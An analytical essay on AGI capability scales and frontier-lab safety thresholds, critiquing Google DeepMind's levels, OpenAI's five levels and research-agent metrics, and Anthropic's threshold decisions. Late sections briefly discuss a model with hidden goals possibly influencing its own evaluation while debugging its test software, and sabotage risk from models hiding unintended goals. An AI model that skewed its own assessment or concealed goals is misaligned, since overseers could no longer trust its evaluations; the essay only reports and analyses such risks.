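The capability levels are also a rough guide to danger. Morris and colleagues thought that extreme risks were most likely to emerge at the Exceptional level and above, and that at lower levels the risks would come mainly from human actions, including misuse. But one hazardous ability can be far more advanced than a model's overall level suggests. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in the same year that Genewein and colleagues considered current models short of Competent AGI.

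### What the authors left open

Morris and colleagues raise three questions about generality without answering them: which tasks count, what proportion of them a system has to master, and whether every general system has to pass certain tasks, such as learning a new skill.

*Levels of AGI* does not propose a benchmark. It describes building one as immensely complex work that would need people from many organisations and disciplines, but it does outline what the benchmark should include. The tasks would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, learning and creativity, and some would be open-ended and need human graders. Testers would keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. This would make it harder to train a model for the test, but an unchanged model could also drop a level as tasks are added.

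"Levels of AGI" can be read as giving more than one rule for the proportion of tasks a system must pass to reach a level. It defines the levels by performance on "most" tasks, and says that for practical purposes a system has a level of generality if it passes "the majority" of the benchmark. It does not set a percentage, but says the figure is expected to be very high, though probably not 100%. To show that a system has not reached a level, however, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. If a model failed a fifth of the tasks, its developer and a critic could therefore both use the paper to support opposite conclusions about whether it had reached the level.

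### One system, three levels

These gaps matter even when everyone agrees on the test results. Suppose a system attempts ten tasks and scores at these percentiles of skilled adults: 99, 95, 92, 91, 90, 70, 60, 52, 40 and 20. It reaches the Competent cut-off on eight tasks and the Expert cut-off on five.

If "most" means more than half, a system must reach a level on at least six of the ten tasks to be rated at that level. This system is then Competent and one task short of Expert. If "most" means nine in ten, its eight tasks are too few for Competent, so it is rated Emerging.

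If someone drops the two weakest tasks, perhaps arguing that they are poor tests of intelligence, five of the remaining eight scores are at the 90th percentile or above. That is more than half, so the system is now rated Expert.

| Tasks that count | "Most" means more than half | "Most" means nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | Competent | Emerging |
| All but the two weakest | Expert | Competent |

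The rating moves so easily because it depends on only one score. If a system must pass *k* tasks, that score is its *k*th-best, which is 70 when six tasks are required and 40 when nine are.

A developer could get the higher rating without leaving out any tasks. If the best task were mathematics, and the developer split it into algebra and geometry with a score of 99 on each, six of the eleven scores would be at least 90 and the system would be rated Expert. A compulsory task could lower the rating. If learning a new skill were compulsory, and were the task on which the system scored 20, the system would be rated Emerging under either rule.

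### Who counts as a skilled adult

The percentiles in the example also depend on the comparison group, which Morris and colleagues limit to adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, they say, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. This is a fairly low standard, since most fluent speakers are not professional writers.

A program's level can depend heavily on the group of people it is compared with. Suppose 1,000 adults know the rules of chess, and 100 of them play in clubs. A program that beats all 900 casual players and 40 of the club players is at the 94th percentile of people who know the rules, which makes it Expert. Among club players, it is only at the 40th percentile, which is below Competent.

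There are good reasons to compare AI with skilled people. Benjamin Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists rather than random people, so beating a random person is not very interesting. The median adult may not be able to do some tasks at all, such as drafting a contract.

But Google DeepMind's own researchers have not kept to this standard. Morris and colleagues justified DALL-E 2's Expert rating by comparing its output with what most people, rather than illustrators, can draw. Genewein and colleagues equate Competent AGI with "median human-level" performance on most cognitive tasks, dropping the word "skilled". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the company's newer cognitive framework, uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A model could therefore be rated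 Competent under one of these standards but not another.

The higher levels are also hard to test statistically. A random sample of 100 skilled adults contains, on average, one person from the top 1%, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none. Estimating the 99th percentile therefore takes a large sample of skilled adults, who are already hard to recruit. No sample can show that a system is better than everyone, though contests against the best players can come close to showing this in games such as chess.

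Genewein and colleagues observe that the human standard also changes, because people become more capable as their technology improves. Morris and colleagues left open whether people in the comparison should be allowed tools, including AI tools. If they are, a model may have to outperform a skilled adult who is using an earlier version of the same model.

### Values in a common language

Morris and colleagues presented the levels as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that such a language cannot be as neutral as it seems. They say intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that, like health, both describes and evaluates. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to call it good, so anyone who defines intelligence or AGI has to decide which behaviour is worth having.

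One such decision is to leave out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this choice unexplained. They also find it mysterious in a paper that emphasizes testability, because testing whether a machine can make coffee is no harder than testing whether it can write well. They argue that favoring mental work over physical work also affects which machines people build.

Morris and colleagues give some explanation for excluding physical tasks. They note that the physical abilities of AI lag behind its other abilities, and that most definitions concentrate on non-physical tasks. But the lag is a poor reason to exclude physical tasks from a scale that compares AI with people, because it means leaving out something AI is bad at. The exclusion could easily affect a rating. If the ten-task system also had to attempt six physical tasks and failed them all, it would reach the Competent cut-off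 on eight tasks out of 16. That is not more than half, so it would drop to Emerging.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also doubt that one language can serve all three purposes. The best scale for assessing risk depends on which risks matter most, and someone worried about human extinction would want different tests from someone worried about harms that AI already causes. They find an unstated preference in how Morris and colleagues treat Mustafa Suleyman's definition, which requires an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues objected to it partly because aiming only at profit could create alignment risks, so avoiding those risks was one of their goals even though they had not listed it.

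Another objection is that adopting a standard can change how people think and act. Sociologists have found that once institutions organise their work around a measure, as universities do with rankings, they take it for granted and begin to change to fit it. Critics have made a similar complaint about the driving-automation levels on which Morris and colleagues modelled theirs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues fear that a standard written by technical experts would make one vision of AI seem inevitable, and they want the people AI affects to have a say, for example through citizens' assemblies.

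The best reply is that Morris and colleagues proposed only a classification. They left the choice of tasks, where most of the value judgements lie, to a benchmark that many parties would build together. They also rejected economic value as the only measure of a task's worth and asked for tasks that people value for social or artistic reasons. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to making value judgements without saying so and to leaving them to a small group, not to the judgements themselves.

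This answers the criticism about tasks better than the one about who decides. Morris and colleagues wanted contributors from many organisations and disciplines, but those contributors would still all be experts. Morris and colleagues had also made some decisions before anyone else could take part, such as excluding physical tasks and comparing systems with skilled adults. More than two years later, Burnell and colleagues at the same company wrote that there was "no clear framework" for measuring progress towards AGI.

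Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reaches a similar verdict by scoring several definitions of AGI on how well they would serve as public standards. The levels score high for their treatment of generality and autonomy, but only "partial" for testability, choice of comparison group and stability over time. Aguilera Briones adds that the choice of benchmark and the power to revise the levels remain tied to Google DeepMind, though this is not evidence that the company rated any system in its own interest. The scores are one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones says others still need to apply the method independently.

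### Ratings since 2023

Most published ratings of newer models either repeat the 2023 placement or rest on someone's judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote in 2025 that systems from around 2024 reached only Emerging AGI, but they were reporting Morris and colleagues' view. An explainer by METR also repeats the placement for ChatGPT and Gemini, so neither source adds an independent rating.

That rating is also out of date. It rested partly on the models' weakness in mathematics, but Genewein and colleagues mention AI that has since written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check. Current models may still belong at level 1, but someone would have to show that they are weak at enough other tasks.

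The original grid lists language models twice, as Competent Narrow AI for a few tasks and as Emerging AGI overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) wrongly states that Morris and colleagues placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of AGI.

In a new assessment in 2026, Todd concluded that models had not reached Competent AGI. Todd thought they were superhuman at recalling information and expert at coding tasks that take several hours, but worse than almost everyone at managing projects longer than a couple of days, navigating visually, dealing with people who try to cheat them, and learning from long experience. Such lists go out of date quickly, and the two-week programming project that Genewein and colleagues describe is already an exception to the weakness on long projects, at least in software.

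Genewein and colleagues agree with Todd that no model is a Competent AGI. They call current models superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough", without giving a test or saying how general would be enough. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two ratings were independent, because Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both *From AGI to ASI* and the original levels paper, and Todd cites the levels paper's own rating as part of the case.

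Others have used the same terms with different meanings. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) draws on the six principles but defines its own three levels and places the systems of that time on the lowest. The research firm Forrester announced the arrival of "competent AGI" in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, citing Astra's results on a set of puzzles. Forrester uses the term for a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. A system that worked only in one domain would be narrow AI on Morris and colleagues' grid. The two verdicts on whether competent AGI exists are compatible because they use different definitions of the term.

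Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) come closest to a measured rating in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They compare two of Google's models with people on two tests, a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. For each test, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. In mathematics, the experts used for comparison averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5, or 1.99 standard deviations above their average.

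If human scores follow a normal curve, as they assume, the results translate into percentiles and so into levels:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98th percentile: Expert | 15th percentile: below Competent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.9th percentile: Expert | 68th percentile: Competent |

Gemini 3 Pro is so close to the Exceptional cut-off in mathematics that its level could depend on the assumption about the curve. That assumption is doubtful there, because the curve implies that about 0.6% of people scored above 15, the highest possible mark. If these two tasks were the whole benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro would be a Competent AGI and Gemini 2.5 Pro would not. Two tasks are too few for a rating, and Morris, Altman and colleagues chose them only to illustrate the method.

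## OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI's five levels have no common basis of comparison. The first is about conversation and the last is about the work of organisations, and OpenAI did not say what increases from one to the other. The performance levels in Google DeepMind's grid, by contrast, all compare an AI system with people doing the same tasks.

Bloomberg's July 2024 report *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* made the levels public and attributed them to executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI. The company considered the levels a work in progress, planned to ask employees, investors and its board for comments, and said it might adjust them over time. It published no test for any level and no rule for deciding when a system had reached one.

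Bloomberg reported one piece of evidence that OpenAI was close to level 2. According to a person familiar with the discussion, executives also used the staff meeting where they presented the levels to demonstrate a research project based on GPT-4, which OpenAI thought showed some new skills close to human reasoning. Asked about the demonstration, OpenAI's spokesperson said only that the company is always testing new capabilities internally.

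### Two sets of definitions

Axios listed the short definitions from OpenAI's document. Bloomberg's article describes some of the levels more fully, and its descriptions do not always match those definitions.

| Level | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's description | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can converse with people | A mode of use |
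| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools | A skill |
| 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting on a user's behalf | A degree of independence |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations | A result |
| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same | A social role |

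The short and longer definitions differ most at levels 3 and 4. ChatGPT could already search the web in July 2024, when OpenAI placed itself at level 1. A search is an action, so OpenAI already had an Agent by the short definition, though it was far from having one by the longer definition. Similarly, much ordinary software can "aid in invention", including the programs engineers use to draw parts, but very little of it comes up with inventions.

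### Five kinds of property

Level 1 is conversation, which is a way of using a model, so reaching it is weak evidence of how much a model can do. OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training an existing language model on dialogue, which made the model far easier to use without teaching it much more about the world.

Level 2 is the easiest to turn into a test, because problem-solving is a skill and testers can give the same problems to models and people. They would still have to choose the problems, and one that seems basic to someone with a doctorate in chemistry may baffle someone with a doctorate in history. OpenAI specified that the person would have no tools but did not say whether the model could use any.

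Level 3 is about how long a system can work alone, but running time is an awkward measure of ability. An agent that finished a week's work in an hour would not need to run for several days, while a worse one could run for a week and achieve nothing. Whether the agent can finish tasks that would take a person several days would be a better test. OpenAI later used human working time in this way to measure its own agents.

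Whether something counts as an innovation depends partly on what other people have already done. A system that independently reinvented the telescope would be as capable as one that invented it first, but it would have produced nothing new. The definition of level 4 also doesn't specify a success rate, so a system could qualify even if nearly all its ideas were bad.

What level 5 requires depends heavily on the size of the organisation, since a bakery and a car manufacturer are both organisations. Some of what organisations do, such as owning property or answering to a court, depends on the law rather than on what a model can do. A company might also get the work done by coordinating thousands of copies of a level 3 model, and it is then unclear whether the model itself has reached level 5 or only the system of copies has.

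### Whether a higher level includes the lower ones

Levels that name different properties can still form a scale if each one requires those below it. Existing systems suggest that OpenAI's levels do not, so the list would probably do badly on Guttman's test. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, aids invention by helping biologists to design drugs, but it cannot hold a conversation. A driverless taxi takes actions for its passengers but cannot solve problems at the level of someone with a doctorate. Many organisations employ nobody with a doctorate, so an AI could in principle do such an organisation's work without being a Reasoner.

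The order of the levels looks doubtful even for OpenAI's own general-purpose models, which OpenAI could fairly say are all it meant to track. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. New theorems are innovations by either definition. OpenAI estimated that in the same month its coding agents completed without help only 35% of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and those tasks are much shorter than several days.

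The comparison is imperfect, because the mathematical model and the coding agents may be different systems. Agents have also completed much longer jobs, such as the two-week software translation that Genewein and colleagues mention. OpenAI's AI can reasonably be placed at level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in parts of software engineering, so no single number describes it. Even the mathematical results show why level 4 needs a success rate. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error the day after releasing them, and revised 14 others.

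### Human level and superintelligence

Another objection is that the upper levels describe superintelligence under a more modest name. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence, roughly, as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in many fields, and he distinguishes three forms. *Speed superintelligence* is like a human mind but much faster, *collective superintelligence* combines many smaller minds, and *quality superintelligence* is much cleverer than any person.

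No individual can do the work of a car manufacturer, so an AI able to do it would plausibly be a collective superintelligence. An Innovator that regularly made discoveries beyond the best scientists would be a quality superintelligence. Even a Reasoner might be a speed superintelligence, since models usually answer much faster than people with doctorates.

The objection works better against Bloomberg's headline, which applies "human-level" to the whole scale, than against OpenAI's document, which uses the term only for level 2. Level 5 also does not necessarily require superintelligence, because OpenAI specified neither the size of the organisation nor how well the AI has to do the work. An AI that did the work of a five-person firm, no better than its staff, would be impressive but not superintelligent.

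The list does not mention AGI, so Goldman asked in 2024 whether AGI belonged at level 4, level 5 or an unlisted level 6, and where superintelligence belonged.

### How executives used the levels

About two months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that o1's reasoning was taking the company from the first level to the beginning of the second, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). The published definitions don't define the beginning of a level, so even thorough testing of o1 could not have shown whether Altman was right.

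Altman kept the levels but became less fond of the term AGI. In an interview Bloomberg published on January 5, 2025, he said that AGI had "become a very sloppy term" and that each of the five levels had people who would call it AGI. He hoped the levels would give "more specific grounding on where we are" than a yes-or-no question could. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes these remarks.

Altman was right that a single yes-or-no question leaves out a lot. But replacing one vague boundary with several is more specific only if each has a rule for deciding when a system has crossed it. Later in the interview, Altman discussed a test that had such a rule. The ARC-AGI challenge, a set of visual puzzles, had a passing score of 85%, and OpenAI's new system scored 87.5%. PYMNTS then claimed in its headline that the model "Passes AGI Threshold", which is a much bigger claim than that it solved the puzzles.

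On January 6, Altman wrote in a blog post that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". *Artificial General Intelligence*, from the newsletter The Enlightened Spectator, points out that Altman did not say which understanding he meant. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, whereas a 2023 post by Altman described it as AI "generally smarter than humans". The newsletter gives two explanations for the changing definition: OpenAI may have been honestly revising a rough idea as it learned more, or it may have kept the term vague because that was useful. The five levels can't settle the matter, because OpenAI never said which of them was AGI.

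Altman also wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce, as TIME reported. This came close to predicting that level 3 would arrive that year, but it also named an effect that people could look for. By August 2025, Altman was calling AGI "not a super useful term" in an interview about GPT-5, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025).

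### An intern and a researcher

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On September 6, 2026, it declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal, "according to our measurements". Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The post does not mention the five levels, though the intern resembles an Agent that works in one occupation and the researcher resembles an Innovator.

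OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that does clearly specified research jobs under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. To see how often its agents succeeded, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine the tasks that researchers gave them between January and July. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

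More figures followed on November 18 in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). They count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Kind of task | Period | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18, 2026 | 79% |
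| Writing the code that runs and serves models | August 1 to October 18, 2026 | 25% |

### Whether the new goals are easier to test

In some ways, the intern goal is easier to test than the five levels. It has a deadline and covers one kind of work. OpenAI also published results, including unfavorable ones such as the 25% for serving code, a figure no one could have obtained from the definition of an Agent.

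OpenAI never said how often an intern has to succeed. If the goal had been to complete at least half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, OpenAI would still have missed it in October, a month after declaring success. With a threshold of 10%, it would have met the goal in March. OpenAI could fairly reply that an intern works under direction and normally needs help, but it did not say how much help is too much.

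The rise between March and October is also hard to interpret. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For example, if agents succeeded at 25% of serving-code tasks and 79% of monitoring tasks throughout, a shift from only serving code to 61% serving code and 39% monitoring would raise the overall rate from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

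The real shift was surely less extreme, but OpenAI reported a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring in its September post. An opposite bias could also hide some of the improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving old and new agents the same tasks.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI did in September, can matter just as much. If a classifier could judge only 60 of 100 tasks and labeled 36 of them successes, the reported rate would be 60%. The true rate could be anywhere from 36%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 76%, if they all succeeded.

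Some of the other published numbers measure effort rather than output. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output. But OpenAI had counted the time agents spent running, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly objects that OpenAI has not shown a matching increase in scientific output. Spending is also a poor measure of output. Median agent use reached $2,400 per researcher per day in October at list prices, but that figure rises whenever people switch to a more expensive model.

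These figures are also hard to compare across companies. The Rundown AI contrasts OpenAI's success rates with Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work, weighted by human working time, while OpenAI's rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers delegated half of all their work and agents completed 46% of that half, agents would be completing 23% of the total.

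METR, an outside evaluator, finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

The 2028 goal is less precise than the intern goal. OpenAI describes an automated researcher that would help advance deep learning and alignment while people supervise it. Kahn describes a more independent system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

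Someone could argue that the goal is nearly met as OpenAI worded it, because researchers at the company said that Codex, its coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI. The goal looks much further away as Kahn worded it, because the researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement, and in August high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what agents produced. OpenAI has until March 2028 to say which version it means, and a claim of success would be more convincing if the company did so well before then.

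### The list as a roadmap

The five levels are best defended as a roadmap. A builder's plan can list the foundations before the roof even though they are not amounts of the same thing. OpenAI could likewise list conversation, reasoning, action and invention in the order it expected to develop them, and the fact that AlphaFold was developed by another route would not undermine that order.

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is upgrading itself* reports that Altman has said of the levels, roughly, that reasoning models would make it possible to develop agents, and that agents would then lead to systems that innovate. This causal claim is more informative than the labels alone because it could be wrong.

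Judged this way, the list has done fairly well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and o1 in 2024. Its median researcher used coding agents modestly at the start of 2026 and daily by August, and the large release of mathematical results came in October. The company had a lot of control over the order, since it chose what to build, but that is normal for a plan. The evidence is weaker for Altman's claim that each stage would lead to the next. A model that reasons well might have produced new proofs without anyone first developing agents that work for days.

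Calling the list a roadmap does not justify everything OpenAI did with it. When OpenAI said it was at level 1 and close to level 2, it was describing what its systems could already do, not what it planned to build. Such a claim needs a test, whatever the list is for. A good roadmap also has dates and some way to tell when each stage is finished, and the 2024 list had neither. The research goals do have dates, but OpenAI has given none for level 5, which it still defines in a single line.

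## Safety levels and capability thresholds

OpenAI could announce that it had reached level 4 of its five levels without having to change anything it does. A capability threshold, by contrast, comes with obligations, so mistakes in either direction do harm. A developer that overlooks a dangerous ability may release a model without the safeguards it needs, while one that wrongly judges a model dangerous delays a product and makes the model refuse harmless requests.

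### If-then commitments

Each commitment pairs an ability (the "if") with safeguards (the "then"). One threshold in Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and controls against theft of the model.

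OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

Google DeepMind's framework refers more directly to harm. In version 3, from September 2025, a model reaches the first cybersecurity level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

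None of these definitions contains a number, and each needs a point of comparison. For weapons, Anthropic has compared the help its models give with what people could achieve using the tools of 2023, so a model can cross the threshold even if rival models already offer the same help. Google DeepMind's definition depends on attackers and defenders as well as the model, so an unchanged model could cross the threshold if defences got worse.

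### From test results to a declared level

Going by Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's process had roughly five steps:

1. Specialist teams test several versions of the model from different points in training, including some without the safety training that makes a model refuse. They count the best score that any version achieves.
2. They compare the scores with cut-offs. A *rule-out* test can show that a model is below a threshold, while a *rule-in* test, which is usually harder, can suggest that it is above.
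3. Where the tests don't settle the matter, they turn to slower evidence, such as trials that compare people working with and without the model, probing by experts, and staff surveys.
4. The teams write a report, and a separate internal team criticises it.
5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide.

No formula connects the fourth step to the fifth. Passing a rule-out test only means the test can no longer rule the ability out, and even passing a rule-in test does not automatically put a model over the threshold.

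On two virology tests, a score below 50% counted as evidence that a model was below the lower of Anthropic's biology thresholds, and a score above 80% as evidence that it was above that threshold. A score in between called for more evidence. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one test and 90% on the other. On the first, it scored lower than two older models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date.

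Anthropic also made one of its warning signs harder to trigger. In a trial for the higher biology threshold, experts with doctorates used the model to write a difficult laboratory protocol, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model whose users averaged three failures would no longer trigger the warning. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6. Comparisons with older models were also shaky because participants had three days with Opus 4.6, four with Opus 4.5 and two with Opus 4.

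Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who declare a model's level also run the business that wants to release it. Anthropic now requires approval from its board and an independent trust for any decision that depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway.

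### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make weapons.

The question was easier to answer for later models. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that its newest model had this ability. This doesn't prove that Opus 4 had it. But if Anthropic had waited for a positive finding before applying the safeguards, it might have released several increasingly capable models without them.

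Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was harder to judge against the research threshold, then called AI R&D-4. To cross it, a model had to be able to do all the work of a remote entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had *saturated* most of the automated tests, meaning that its scores were too high to rule out that ability. On a test of making code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set of tools. Anthropic had set the mark at 300-fold, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work.

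The finding therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given positive answers, partly because several of their other answers seemed inconsistent with a positive one. For example, some thought the model could not handle week-long tasks even with help. All five either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as zero out of 16.

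The five may well have misunderstood the question. But Anthropic describes no follow-up with the other eleven, some of whom may have had a harder threshold in mind. Following up only on positive answers can lower the count but not raise it. Anthropic set no cut-off in advance, though it expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers across most kinds of work, so five out of 16 might not have been enough even without the follow-up.

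The staff had good reasons for doubt. They reported that the model lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. They estimated that it raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. This range suggests either that the model helped some people far more than others or that people are bad at judging how much it helps them.

Another difficulty was that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A model with hidden goals could in principle have influenced its own assessment. Anthropic found no sign of such goals and did not consider the risk significant in this case, but expected the problem to grow.

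Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it still did most of what its policy would have required if the model had. Those requirements were ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* argues that the company's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. It puts the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage at "very low but not negligible". Because Anthropic wrote the report anyway, the opinions of the 16 people mattered much less.

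### What Anthropic changed in version 3

Later in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, saying that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", that governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and that some safeguards planned for the highest levels might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers it currently impossible to secure a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

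The rewrite of Anthropic's policy changed the capability thresholds less than it changed what the company commits to do when a model reaches them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The new policy commits Anthropic to a delay mainly in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. The company remains free to pause at other times.

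One argument for letting safety commitments depend on competitors' behavior is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful developer sets the pace. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI said it might release a model at "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one, although OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The same declared level can therefore lead to different actions depending on what competitors do.

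Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, in place of fixed lists of controls for future levels. It publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, which it grades publicly, and a risk report every three to six months. These reports can include uncertainty that a yes-or-no threshold leaves out. The disadvantage, as Anthropic acknowledges, is that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

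### A threshold for AI research

The new policy also dropped the test of replacing an entry-level researcher, a threshold that Opus 4.6 had nearly reached weeks earlier. The new threshold for automated research is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. A separate threshold now covers sabotage.

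Anthropic has since revised the second condition twice. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant double the progress, not double the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded cases where AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. If progress would have halved without AI, and AI restored it to its old speed, the rate would be double what it would have been without AI. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress would not be getting faster. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

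Progress has doubled in speed if AI development improves as much in one year as it normally would in two. For example, if normal progress makes AI development 9 times more effective in a year, doubled progress would make it 9 × 9, or 81, times more effective in the same time.

Establishing whether the pace of AI progress has doubled is much harder. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the full version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. In the example above, that would mean a 76-fold improvement instead of the 81-fold improvement that doubling would give. Estimates of AI progress are nowhere near accurate enough to tell the two apart.

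METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, even though it was unsettled whether they had crossed the threshold.

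In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is relevant to the threshold but does not show how much faster research is going. Anthropic based it on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work. If Claude's 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Under the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead 50% of the work to double the speed. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

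In early September, Anthropic still considered Mythos 5.1 much less capable than its human researchers, and METR's findings were consistent with this. However, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own, so it could offer a second opinion on Anthropic's evidence but had little fully independent evidence.

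In the November 9 system card for its next model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. But the next day, in an amendment to its share prospectus, the company told investors it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

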